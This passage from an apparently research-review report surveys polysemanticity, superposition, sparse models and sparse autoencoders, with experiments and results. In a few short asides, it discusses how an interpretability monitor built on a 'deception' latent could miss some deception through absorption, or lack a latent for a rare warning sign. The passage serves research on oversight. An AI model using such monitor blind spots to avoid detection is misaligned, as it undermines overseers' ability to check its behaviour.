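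*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network represented its 100 inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Such directions typically overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so the residual connection mixed a little of the other inputs into each one. The units had to compensate for this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs, so the layer was learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing.

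When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without M. When they replaced M with random matrices, the advantage grew with the size of the entries until the entries reached about 0.03. The units' weights also lay mostly in the 50 directions in which M was strongest.

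Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network by hand from M alone. It beat the baseline too, but by less than the trained network did, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Even so, a network really computing 100 ReLUs should have kept its advantage when the mixing disappeared.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then described a version that does seem to share its units among computations. Heimersheim co-wrote all three studies. The new network again had 100 inputs and 50 units, but no residual connection, and each input was active 2% of the time. It still computed only half the ReLUs when trained on the usual squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

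The exponent in the loss can determine whether a network does better by sharing a unit between two features or by dropping one of them. Suppose it can either leave an error of 0.7 on one feature and none on the other, or share a unit and leave an error of 0.5 on both. The squared errors add up to 0.49 for dropping and 0.50 for sharing, so dropping is slightly better. The fourth powers add up to 0.24 for dropping and 0.125 for sharing, so sharing is better.

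Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how much the error varied across features by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. The ratio was 0.999 for the network trained on squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for networks trained with exponents from 2.5 to 8.

The shared solution is a code in which each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 units, and each unit belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights approximately invert the input weights. When the researchers moved the activations produced by one feature onto the units of another, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every case they tried. Because of interference, the network's outputs are too small, about 81% of the correct value for a single active feature.

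The details of the code hardly matter. A simplified network with the same sets of units but only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with 28 times for the solution that ignores half the features. When the researchers instead generated the sets at random and adjusted them to reduce their overlaps, the loss was 1.12 times the trained network's, so there was nothing special about which features shared a unit. Because each feature relies on several units, removing one unit should weaken about eleven functions without abolishing any of them.

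This is good evidence that training can produce polysemantic units that compute, but it comes from a single layer and an unusual loss. In a network with 1,000 features and 500 units, the researchers checked only that the errors were evenly spread. Language models normally train on a different loss from the two compared here, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token, and the experiments don't show whether that loss favours sharing or dropping.

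### Looking for mixing in language models

Researchers could adapt neuroscientists' methods to test directly whether polysemantic units in language models compute. They would vary two or more properties of a text independently and measure how much of each unit's activation the sum of their separate effects explains. They would then count the labellings a linear readout could produce, remove the part of the activation that depends on combinations of properties, and check whether the model performs worse. Little work of this kind has been published, and the closest studies cover only parts of the test.

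*Everyone Was Right* (2026) comes closest to measuring nonlinear mixing. It divides a model's activations into an effect of the word, an effect of its class, such as its part of speech, and an interaction, which is the part that the sum of those two effects doesn't account for. In the deepest layer of three models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the interaction was a larger part of the representation than the part of speech by itself, scoring 0.10 to 0.12 compared with 0.05 to 0.07. But the measure applies to the whole layer rather than to single units, and a random layer would also produce some interaction.

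Studies of single units have looked for specialisation instead. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 0.1% of units most selective for each of 46 tasks in six models. Ablating the units chosen for one language task reduced performance by 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. This is causal evidence of a division of labour, though picking the most selective units makes specialists easier to find and reveals little about the other 99.9%. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) found some units that carried information about two benchmarks and others that carried information about only one. Such a test would classify a unit as mixed whether it added two signals or combined them nonlinearly.

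In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models a text version of a task much like the one Bernardi and colleagues gave monkeys, with nonsense words in place of the images. In some sessions, after the rules switched and the models made one error, they answered correctly about 80% of the time on the next word. In those sessions, their activations had a geometry that supports generalisation across conditions. When the researchers trained the higher layers towards such a geometry, such sessions became 2.7 times as common.

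That intervention goes further than most of the brain experiments, although the extra training may have changed more than the geometry. The result is evidence for the benefit of orderly representations that transfer, not of varied nonlinear mixing. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. In the middle layers of the models it studied, activations varied along fewer dimensions, while probes for abstract rules transferred better to new vocabulary. However, its measure of dimensionality counts the directions in which neighbouring activations vary, so it can't be compared directly with the count of labellings in monkeys.

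Language models may also correct errors in the way that computing in superposition would require. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to the activations barely altered the output, as if the model were rounding the activations back to a standard value. They regard this as weak evidence, and it would be equally consistent with a model that only needs to protect stored features from noise.

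## Do AI models get better or worse when their units are made to specialise?

The answer depends on whether the models get extra units. In small language models with a fixed number of units, limiting how many can be active at once makes each unit easier to interpret but makes the model slightly worse. Networks with more units and fewer connections per unit can do better with the same number of weights. But the language models with the most readable internal workings have needed far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability.

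Experiments that change how much units specialise test the resource view more directly than observations of finished models do. Suppose researchers train two networks of the same size and impose a rule about specialisation on one of them. The other network can also use any weights that satisfy the rule, so the rule cannot lower the best achievable loss on the training data. If the restricted network does better on new data, the rule must have reduced overfitting or helped training find better weights. Adding units, by contrast, can lower the best achievable training loss, because a larger network can compute things that a smaller one cannot.

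### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested whether image classifiers need units that respond more strongly to one class of image than to others. Earlier studies had mostly removed units from trained networks, which shows how much a trained network relies on a unit but not whether the network had to develop selective units.

Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training. For each unit, they took its average response to the class that activated it most (μ₁) and its average response to all the other classes (μ₂), and calculated

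class selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The training loss was the usual loss minus α times the network's mean selectivity, so a positive α rewarded selectivity and a negative α penalised it.

Penalising selectivity improved the accuracy of ResNet18, an image classifier, on the Tiny ImageNet dataset. With α at −1, mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity reached 0.12, and fell further when selectivity dropped below 0.10. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a similar network lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20.

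Rewarding selectivity did harm. Even the smallest reward they tried lowered ResNet18's accuracy significantly, and the largest reduced it to about 25%.

The penalty might have rotated class selectivity away from the units' axes instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the weighted sums of units with the highest class selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. So rotation does not explain the result.

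The experiment is often relevant to arguments about polysemanticity, but class selectivity and monosemanticity are different properties. Suppose a unit in a ten-class network detects fur. It responds with strength 1 to cats, dogs, deer and horses, and not at all to the other six classes. Its selectivity is (1 − 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5. Another unit responds with strength 1 to cats' ears and ships' masts, and to nothing else. Its selectivity is (1 − 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.8. A reward for class selectivity would therefore favour the second unit, which is polysemantic, over the first, which is monosemantic.

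This may also be why the reward reduced accuracy so much. A network that has to tie each unit to one class cannot easily share a fur detector among four animals and may have to build four of them. The reward also did not produce units that stay silent until a rare feature appears. Most units still responded to at least 80% of images after accuracy had dropped. The study is good evidence that image classifiers do not need class-selective units, but it does not show whether they benefit from polysemantic ones.

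### More units with the same number of weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing polysemanticity itself. They trained a network, replaced each unit with two or more copies and divided the original unit's inputs among the copies without overlap. They also removed the smallest weights until the network had as many nonzero weights as before. Then they trained the split network and the original for the same additional time.

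The first task used 32 on-off inputs in eight groups of four. The network had to detect whether all four inputs in any group were on. The original network, with eight units, was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each unit in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when they were divided at random.

Random splits may have done less well here because they often separate the inputs of a group. Dividing 32 inputs into two random halves keeps a particular group of four together only about 10% of the time. With eight units to split, there is a chance of about 0.9⁸, or 43%, that no copy receives all four inputs. Random splitting helps by making it rarer for one unit to receive all the inputs of two groups. For large layers, Kong and colleagues calculate that doubling the units in this way reduces the expected number of such cases by a factor of 2⁷, or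 128.

They also measured each feature's capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues defined it. In networks that started with eight units and had eight groups to detect, total capacity rose from 3.9 dimensions to 7.0 after informed splits and 6.8 after random ones. However, capacity measures overlap between feature directions, not how many features a unit responds to. Tracing connections gave more direct evidence. After an informed split, fewer connections generally served two or more groups.

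On real images, random splits usually did about as well as splits based on estimated features. The table shows the test accuracy of small classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Their inputs were vectors produced by CLIP, an OpenAI image model. The last column is a control in which the copies had the same number of connections but could share inputs.

| Units before splitting | Not split | Random split, separate inputs | Random split, overlapping inputs |
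|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from keeping the inputs separate, which prevents features from colliding. That fits the results for the wider networks, where the control did worse than the unsplit network, but the gain there was less than one percentage point. In the narrowest networks, where the gains were large, the control did as well or nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from having more units with sparser connections.

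A shortage of units does seem to have held the narrow networks back. With ten units, a random split added 0.8 points when there were 40 classes and 5.9 points when there were 100. When the part of the network that processed the images was still learning, random splits again did about as well as informed ones in most tests. The clear exceptions were classifiers that had only four or eight units and the larger of two input sizes. With eight units, the unsplit network never rose above chance (1%), while a random split reached 14.9% and an informed split 42.3%. Kong and colleagues tested no transformers, so their results may not carry over to language models.

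These findings are compatible with those of Leavitt and Morcos. A unit that detects one texture shared by many classes would be consistent with both, since it has low class selectivity and responds to a single feature.

### Limiting how many units can be active

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran the best-controlled test in language models, training 35 small models on simple children's stories. Each model had five MLP layers, the kind whose units most of this debate is about. In each of these layers, only the K units with the largest activations kept their values, and the rest were set to zero. K was 8, 16, 32 or 64, and some models had no limit. The models had between 256 and 16,384 units per layer.

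To find out how specialised the units were, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe a unit based on the passages that activated it most. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the unit. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Units per layer | Limit on active units | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | none | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
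| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The limit on activity produced most of the increase in score, while width alone made little difference. The model with 8,192 units and no limit had plenty of units to specialise but mostly did not, which fits the earlier evidence that sharing can persist without a shortage of units.

The limit also had a cost. Across the 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to

(units per layer)^−0.038 × K^−0.015.

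Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by a factor of 8^0.015, or about 3%. Making up for that takes about 2.3 times as many units (8^(0.015/0.038)). Korznikov and colleagues regard this as an encouraging trade-off. The comparison with unrestricted models is less favourable. Specialising to this degree took eight times as many units, since the model with 8,192 units and a limit of eight had about the same loss as the one with 1,024 units and no limit.

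Calculating the layer's output takes little computation because only eight units are active. But the layer must first calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest, so the extra units still add computation. The models were also tiny by current standards, and all of them started from the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

Korznikov and colleagues then ran the experiment in reverse by training a narrower, unrestricted layer to imitate a sparse one. Each unit in the narrower layer mixed the roles of about 150 sparse units. This is good evidence that a shortage of units can cause polysemanticity in a layer that processes real language, not just in toy models with invented features.

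### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted models' connections instead of their activity. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily serve many concepts, and spreading one concept over many units uses up connections.

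The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still perform the task when everything else was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code.

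The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One unit detects that a string has opened, and another records which kind of mark opened it. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, then copies this record to the end of the string. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance, so the models did use these circuits.

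Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of parameters fixed, including zeros, shrank its circuits but raised its loss. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. This agrees with Kong and colleagues' result, here in a transformer whose units were not split after training.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these wider, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as ordinary models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. The training method also left many units permanently inactive. Better software could reduce the computing power needed, but Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

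Training a sparse model does not have to take a lot of computation. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) found that sparse language models matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about a tenth to an eighth of the arithmetic when training data were limited. But its degree of sparsity was chosen to make the best use of computation, whereas Gao and colleagues chose theirs to make circuits readable. Doing less arithmetic also does not always save time on real hardware.

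Even Gao and colleagues' models kept some polysemantic units, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. The team offers two explanations. A little superposition across small groups of units may help the model, or the models may still have been too narrow, with thousands of units per layer where SAEs often have millions of latents. If the second explanation is right, the remaining polysemanticity should disappear as the models get wider. Testing this would be difficult. Barez and colleagues report that, a year later, it was still hard to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

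*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested how far the specialisation extends. The researchers removed single weights from a model and recorded where in a text its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speaking". The researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked, on new text, whether this reversed the effect of removing it.

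By the strictest version of this test, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable rule. The fairest comparison is between a sparse and a non-sparse model by Drori (2026) with the same architecture. In the sparse model, 9.6% of weights had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% in the other. Most nonzero weights in sparse models therefore still lack a simple description. Many of them have very small effects, though, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the test.

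### Mixed results from gentler methods

In 2022, a team at the AI developer Anthropic introduced an activation function, the softmax linear unit, to encourage specialisation in language models without making them sparse. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, it increased the share of units that respond to a single concept without making the model worse. That would count against the resource view. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that its inventors acknowledged that lowering a unit's activity can hide its other meanings without removing them. If later layers can still use the weak signals, the model may have lost little accuracy because its units were still mixing concepts almost as much as before.

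*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) reports that Llama models improved when a penalty on correlated activations was added to their training on human preferences, a stage in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. The penalty made activations more diverse, widened the gap between the models' scores for good and bad answers, and improved results on three datasets. The paper presents this as the clearest evidence so far that monosemanticity makes models more capable.

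However, the penalty is a poor proxy for monosemanticity. The two rotated units from the start of this report, (f − d)/√2 and (f + d)/√2, have a covariance equal to half the difference between the variances of f and d. If "French" and "mentions a dog" vary independently and by the same amount, the two units are uncorrelated, yet both respond to both features. The penalty could therefore have improved the models without making any unit more specialised.

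Neither this study nor Leavitt and Morcos' is strong evidence for or against polysemantic units, although one seems to favour specialisation and the other to oppose it. Each changed a property that polysemantic units can also have. Each also compared networks of the same size, so any gain came from better training or less overfitting.

### What larger models do by themselves

If mixing were only a response to a shortage of units, we might expect larger models to specialise more. Dravid and colleagues found that some of their units do. They studied Rosetta Neurons, their name for units that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew more slowly than the total number of units, in proportion to that total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7.

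The total number of units rose fiftyfold, from about 40,000 to 2 million. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of shared units would grow about tenfold, so their share of the total would fall to about a fifth of its earlier value. The shared units also became more selective with scale, while the others stayed mixed. Vision models followed a similar pattern, but untrained networks did not.

Dravid and colleagues propose an explanation close to the account of capacity described earlier. As a network grows, more of its important features get their own units, but it also starts to represent many less important features, which still have to share units. These less important features increase in number faster than the features with their own units, so a larger model can contain more specialised units and still be mostly polysemantic.

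This result is observational, so it can't show that specialisation made the larger models better. The method also favours specialised units, because two models are unlikely to mix the same unrelated features in the same unit. That could explain why the shared units are more selective than the rest, but not why the gap widens as models grow.

In a larger model, a monitor that relied only on such units would have more of them to use, and they would probably be easier to interpret. But they would cover a smaller share of what the model represents.

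### Units, weights and computing power

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from what each experiment kept the same.

| Experiment | Kept the same | Changed | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Morcos | Units | Higher class selectivity | Worse |
| Leavitt and Morcos | Units | Lower class selectivity | Better or little changed |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Units | Fewer active at once | Slightly worse |
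| Gao and colleagues | Total parameters | Fewer nonzero weights | Worse |
| Gao and colleagues | Nonzero weights | Wider model | Better |
| Kong and colleagues | Nonzero weights | More units | Better, mainly in narrow networks |

Leaving aside class selectivity, which is a different property, the results are what we would expect if mixing features saves units. When the number of units is fixed, making them specialise leaves less room for other features. With more units, the network can separate features and still keep them. Shi and colleagues measure the benefit of superposition by comparing a layer with the best layer of equal width whose feature directions don't overlap, so the benefit they measure is also relative to a given width.

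A network with enough units may behave the same without polysemanticity. *DUNE* (2026) describes a way to replace a polysemantic unit in a trained network with several specialised ones without changing the network's behaviour. If this works widely, polysemanticity is a resource in the way file compression is, useful only because space is limited.

The experiments in the table barely test the neuroscientists' claim that varied mixing lets an animal change only a readout to learn tasks it could not have foreseen. They measured how well networks did on the kind of task the networks had trained for. A fairer test would take a specialised model and a mixed one with equal loss, freeze both, and compare how well linear readouts learn new tasks from their activations. Researchers could run a small version now, because the models released by Korznikov and colleagues include such a pair.

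Computing power is usually the main constraint on developers of large models. Gao and colleagues estimate that readable sparse circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading model from them. They suggest leaving the ordinary model's units mixed and training a smaller sparse model alongside it, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. The sparse model would cover only a narrow subject, such as deception. In early tests, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated that change back to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark.

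## What should methods that separate features aim for?

For now, methods that separate features should aim for descriptions that serve one stated purpose and that researchers can check by changing the model's activity. A complete list of a model's features would be more valuable, but the most widely used method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), does not reliably produce one. And if a model computes with combinations of features, even a complete list of separate features would leave out part of how it works.

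### Rebuilding activations from a dictionary

An SAE takes a layer's activation vector h and processes it in two steps:

- latents: z = ReLU(Uh + b)
- rebuilt vector: ĥ = Dz + c

Each row of U is a detector for one latent. Multiplying it by h measures how strongly h points in the detector's direction, and b sets the threshold this reading has to pass. Each column of D is the direction a latent adds to the rebuilt vector, in proportion to its activation. The constant c is the same for every input. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to minimise the average of

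‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes the SAE to use few latents at once. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents for a 2,304-dimensional layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 80 to 320 active at a time.

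In the earlier example of three features in a plane, an SAE whose detectors and dictionary directions matched the three feature directions would rebuild h exactly whenever only one feature was active. But an SAE is trained only on the activations and has to learn the directions from them.

The penalty also distorts the readings. For a feature of strength a, at right angles to all the others, the best latent value z minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. Each reading is therefore too low by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 does not activate its latent.

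The method assumes that each feature is linear (represented by a direction) and one-dimensional (described by a single strength). It also assumes that few features are active at once and that each is fully present in the layer under study. Even when all these assumptions hold, different dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

### A latent with a hole in it

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" with a direction w₁ and the word "short" with an orthogonal direction w₂. The second feature never occurs without the first, because "short" starts with S. The table shows two dictionaries that both reconstruct every input exactly.

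| Input | Dictionary 1: S latent, "short" latent | Dictionary 2: S latent, "short" latent |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" (w₁) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" (w₁ + w₂) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

In dictionary 2, the "short" latent adds w₁ + w₂ instead of w₂ alone, so the S latent can stay inactive. Total activity on "short" falls from 2 to 1, or to √2 if every dictionary direction must have length one. The penalty therefore favours dictionary 2, even though its S latent fails to activate on "short". This failure is called absorption, and *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that it lowers the penalty without affecting the reconstruction. Superposition doesn't cause the failure here, since the two directions don't overlap.

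Shi and colleagues describe a real case from the same work. A latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a latent specific to that word. Removing the specific latent cut the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6 points, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the specific latent's direction that a first-letter probe would read. So the "short" latent was carrying the first-letter information that the S latent carried for most other S words.

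A monitor that relied on a "deception" latent could miss some deception in the same way, perhaps a type common enough to have its own latent. Looking at the inputs that most strongly activate the "deception" latent would not reveal the problem, because those inputs would all be real examples of deception.

### If the model computes with the combination

Absorption is harder to judge when the combination of features has an effect of its own. In the earlier example of the mouse, a linear readout could compare the fruit (s) with the smell on the other mouse's breath (c) only if some cell carried their product. Suppose a layer carries all three signals at right angles, so that h = s·w₁ + c·w₂ + sc·w₃. An SAE could use three latents for s, c and sc, or three for "only the fruit is strawberry", "only the breath is strawberry" and "both are".

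Both dictionaries rebuild h exactly. If all directions have length one, then when both signals are on, the first dictionary has a total activity of 3 and the second has √3, or about 1.7. The penalty therefore favours the second, which has no latent for the fruit by itself, even though the layer carries that signal and later units may use it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature composition and gives the example of an SAE that learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

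It would be just as wrong to assume that every such latent is an artefact and split it into its parts. If we describe "both are strawberry" as fruit plus breath, we lose their product, and no weighted sum of fruit and breath can detect a match. Even an SAE with separate latents for fruit, breath and their product is more likely to lose the product than the other two. Bernardi and colleagues' geometry suggests that a combination should be weaker than the pure signals if the representation is to transfer to new conditions, and the sparsity penalty suppresses weak latents first.

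We can't tell from the activations alone which description is right. Researchers would have to remove the product from the layer and check whether the model stops detecting matches while still recognising each fruit.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption by changing how the SAE is trained. Their design, named after Matryoshka dolls, trains nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the activations on their own. In their largest dictionary, of 65,536 latents, these groups were the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. If the first group contains the S latent but not the "short" latent, its squared error on the word "short" is 2 when the S latent is inactive and 1 when it fires. Training therefore favors keeping the more general S latent active.

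With an average of 40 active latents in Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 for a standard design to 0.05. The SAE also needed one latent for each first letter instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

The absorption rate and the number of latents per letter come from one spelling task, and Shi and colleagues note that the absorption measure depends on hand-set thresholds. In models trained on board games, where researchers know many of the properties to look for, the Matryoshka design did no better than others. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that the design leaves some SAE problems unsolved. The nesting makes an SAE arrange its latents from general to specific whether or not the model organises its features that way.

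### Are the latents the model's own features?

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true of language models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A developer looking for a rare warning sign could therefore have an SAE that scores well overall but has no latent for that sign.

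In a second experiment, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but restricted what the SAEs could learn. Some had a dictionary (D) fixed at random directions, and others had fixed random detectors (U). A "soft-frozen" version could adjust its dictionary directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The editing test in the table measures whether changing an SAE's latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris.

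| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen dictionary | Frozen dictionary | Frozen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAEs' latents were also almost as easy to describe in words as the trained SAEs' latents, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. At one setting, the single best latent in an SAE with a fully frozen dictionary identified a named concept as well as the trained SAE's best latent did. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests does not show that an SAE has found meaningful features, though they say they are criticizing the tests, not judging SAEs.

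The closest matches come mostly from soft-frozen dictionaries, which are much less random than they sound. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAEs therefore had a lot of room to learn, and the fully frozen ones were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Shi and colleagues also cite a test by Makelov and colleagues on a well-studied task in GPT-2 small, where an SAE with a frozen dictionary controlled the model's behaviour much less well than trained ones did. Training evidently improves the directions, but the fact that a latent is easy to describe is weak evidence that it matches a feature the model uses.

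The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when an SAE's dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts the smaller dictionary already covered, but with fewer active latents. Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. According to Shi and colleagues, it explained 55% of the variation among 49,152 directions, using about four of its own latents for each. If latents can be broken down like this, they may not be the smallest units, although this test examined only the dictionary and not how the model uses it.

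Evidence is mixed on whether repeated training finds the same latents. In one experiment by Leask and colleagues, 94% of the latents in an SAE had a close match in another SAE trained from different random weights. Work by Gerasimov and colleagues, also covered by Shi and colleagues, suggests that the latents without a match matter less individually and that groups of them span similar subspaces in each run. A subspace may therefore be a more stable target than a single latent.

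### Circles and leftovers

Some features don't fit the format of an SAE. If a model places the days of the week on a circle, an SAE can give each day its own latent and rebuild the circle's seven points exactly. Every label would be correct, but the list of labels wouldn't show that adding three days is a rotation by three-sevenths of a turn.

Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Engels and colleagues in which copying only the circular part of the activations from one prompt to another changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B nearly as much as copying the whole layer. The circle therefore affects the models' answers, but this doesn't show that they calculate by rotation. GPT-2 small has clean circles too, yet it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. Prieto and colleagues showed that a network can produce such a circle by compressing several correlated features.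 In that case, one latent per item may be a fair description.

Features may also develop over several layers. Some latents in SAEs trained on many layers at once extend across most of those layers, so a dictionary for one layer would capture only part of such a feature.

An SAE's reconstruction error isn't random noise either. Engels and colleagues could predict its size from the original activations with scores of 0.70 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Larger dictionaries tended to fail in the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding latents may not fix these failures. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the error made up only 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, a small language model, but removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model on a grammar task.

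Two views of polysemanticity support aiming for a full inventory of features. The obstacle view holds that mixed units hide separate features, and the view that mixing is a resource for storage holds that stored features remain separate even when their directions overlap. But neither view guarantees that an SAE will find these features. Google's open collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models took more than a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3, and its creators warn that many of the latents probably overlap.

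### A description for one purpose

A description can be useful without being complete. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this with SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted signal from a classifier. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could learn to use either one. On balanced test data, its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9% of the time. Its accuracy on profession fell to 24.4% in the group where it did worst.

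The researchers identified the 67 latents that most influenced the classifier. A person looked at what activated each one and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession.

| Classifier | Accuracy in the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% |
| 55 random latents switched off | 24.4% |
| 55 chosen latents switched off | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.9% |

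The random control shows that the improvement came from choosing the right latents. Removing latents also worked better than removing individual units, giving 62.9% compared with 41.5% when the researchers allowed themselves to use balanced data to choose what to remove. But they set the latents to zero and the units to their average values, so the comparison is not quite fair.

SHIFT did not beat every alternative. In Gemma-2-2B, it reached 50.0% before retraining and 92.9% after, while a simple classifier built from 20 hand-picked keywords reached 86.7%. SHIFT also needed a person to recognise gender as the wrong signal. Still, it separated gender from profession, which an ordinary probe could not have done with the same training data because the labels for the two were identical.

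*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person in this procedure with a language model, and the SAEs again helped to remove unwanted signals. About 85% of the benefit appeared in the first 10% of SAE training. However, Shi and colleagues cite an audit in which a benchmark score based on this approach ranked a dictionary containing true features, with exact activations, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Success at removing a signal is therefore a poor guide to whether the latents are the model's own features, though they don't need to be if the goal is only to correct a classifier.

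This modest aim suits the accident view best. If features share units because of the choice of axes or the random starting weights, the sharing needs no explanation, and any set of directions that meets this aim is good enough. To detect a concept named in advance, a single probe may be enough, and it usually outperforms SAE latents.

### Following the computation

If polysemantic units compute, researchers need a description of operations as well as of features. A transcoder is a step in that direction. It resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Suppose latent i in one transcoder has activation zᵢ and adds direction Dᵢ to the residual stream, and latent j in a later one has detector uⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j is then

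zᵢ × (Dᵢ · uⱼ).

The second factor depends only on the transcoders' weights, so researchers can calculate it once for all inputs. In the original model, the corresponding path runs through the MLP's nonlinear units and changes with the input.

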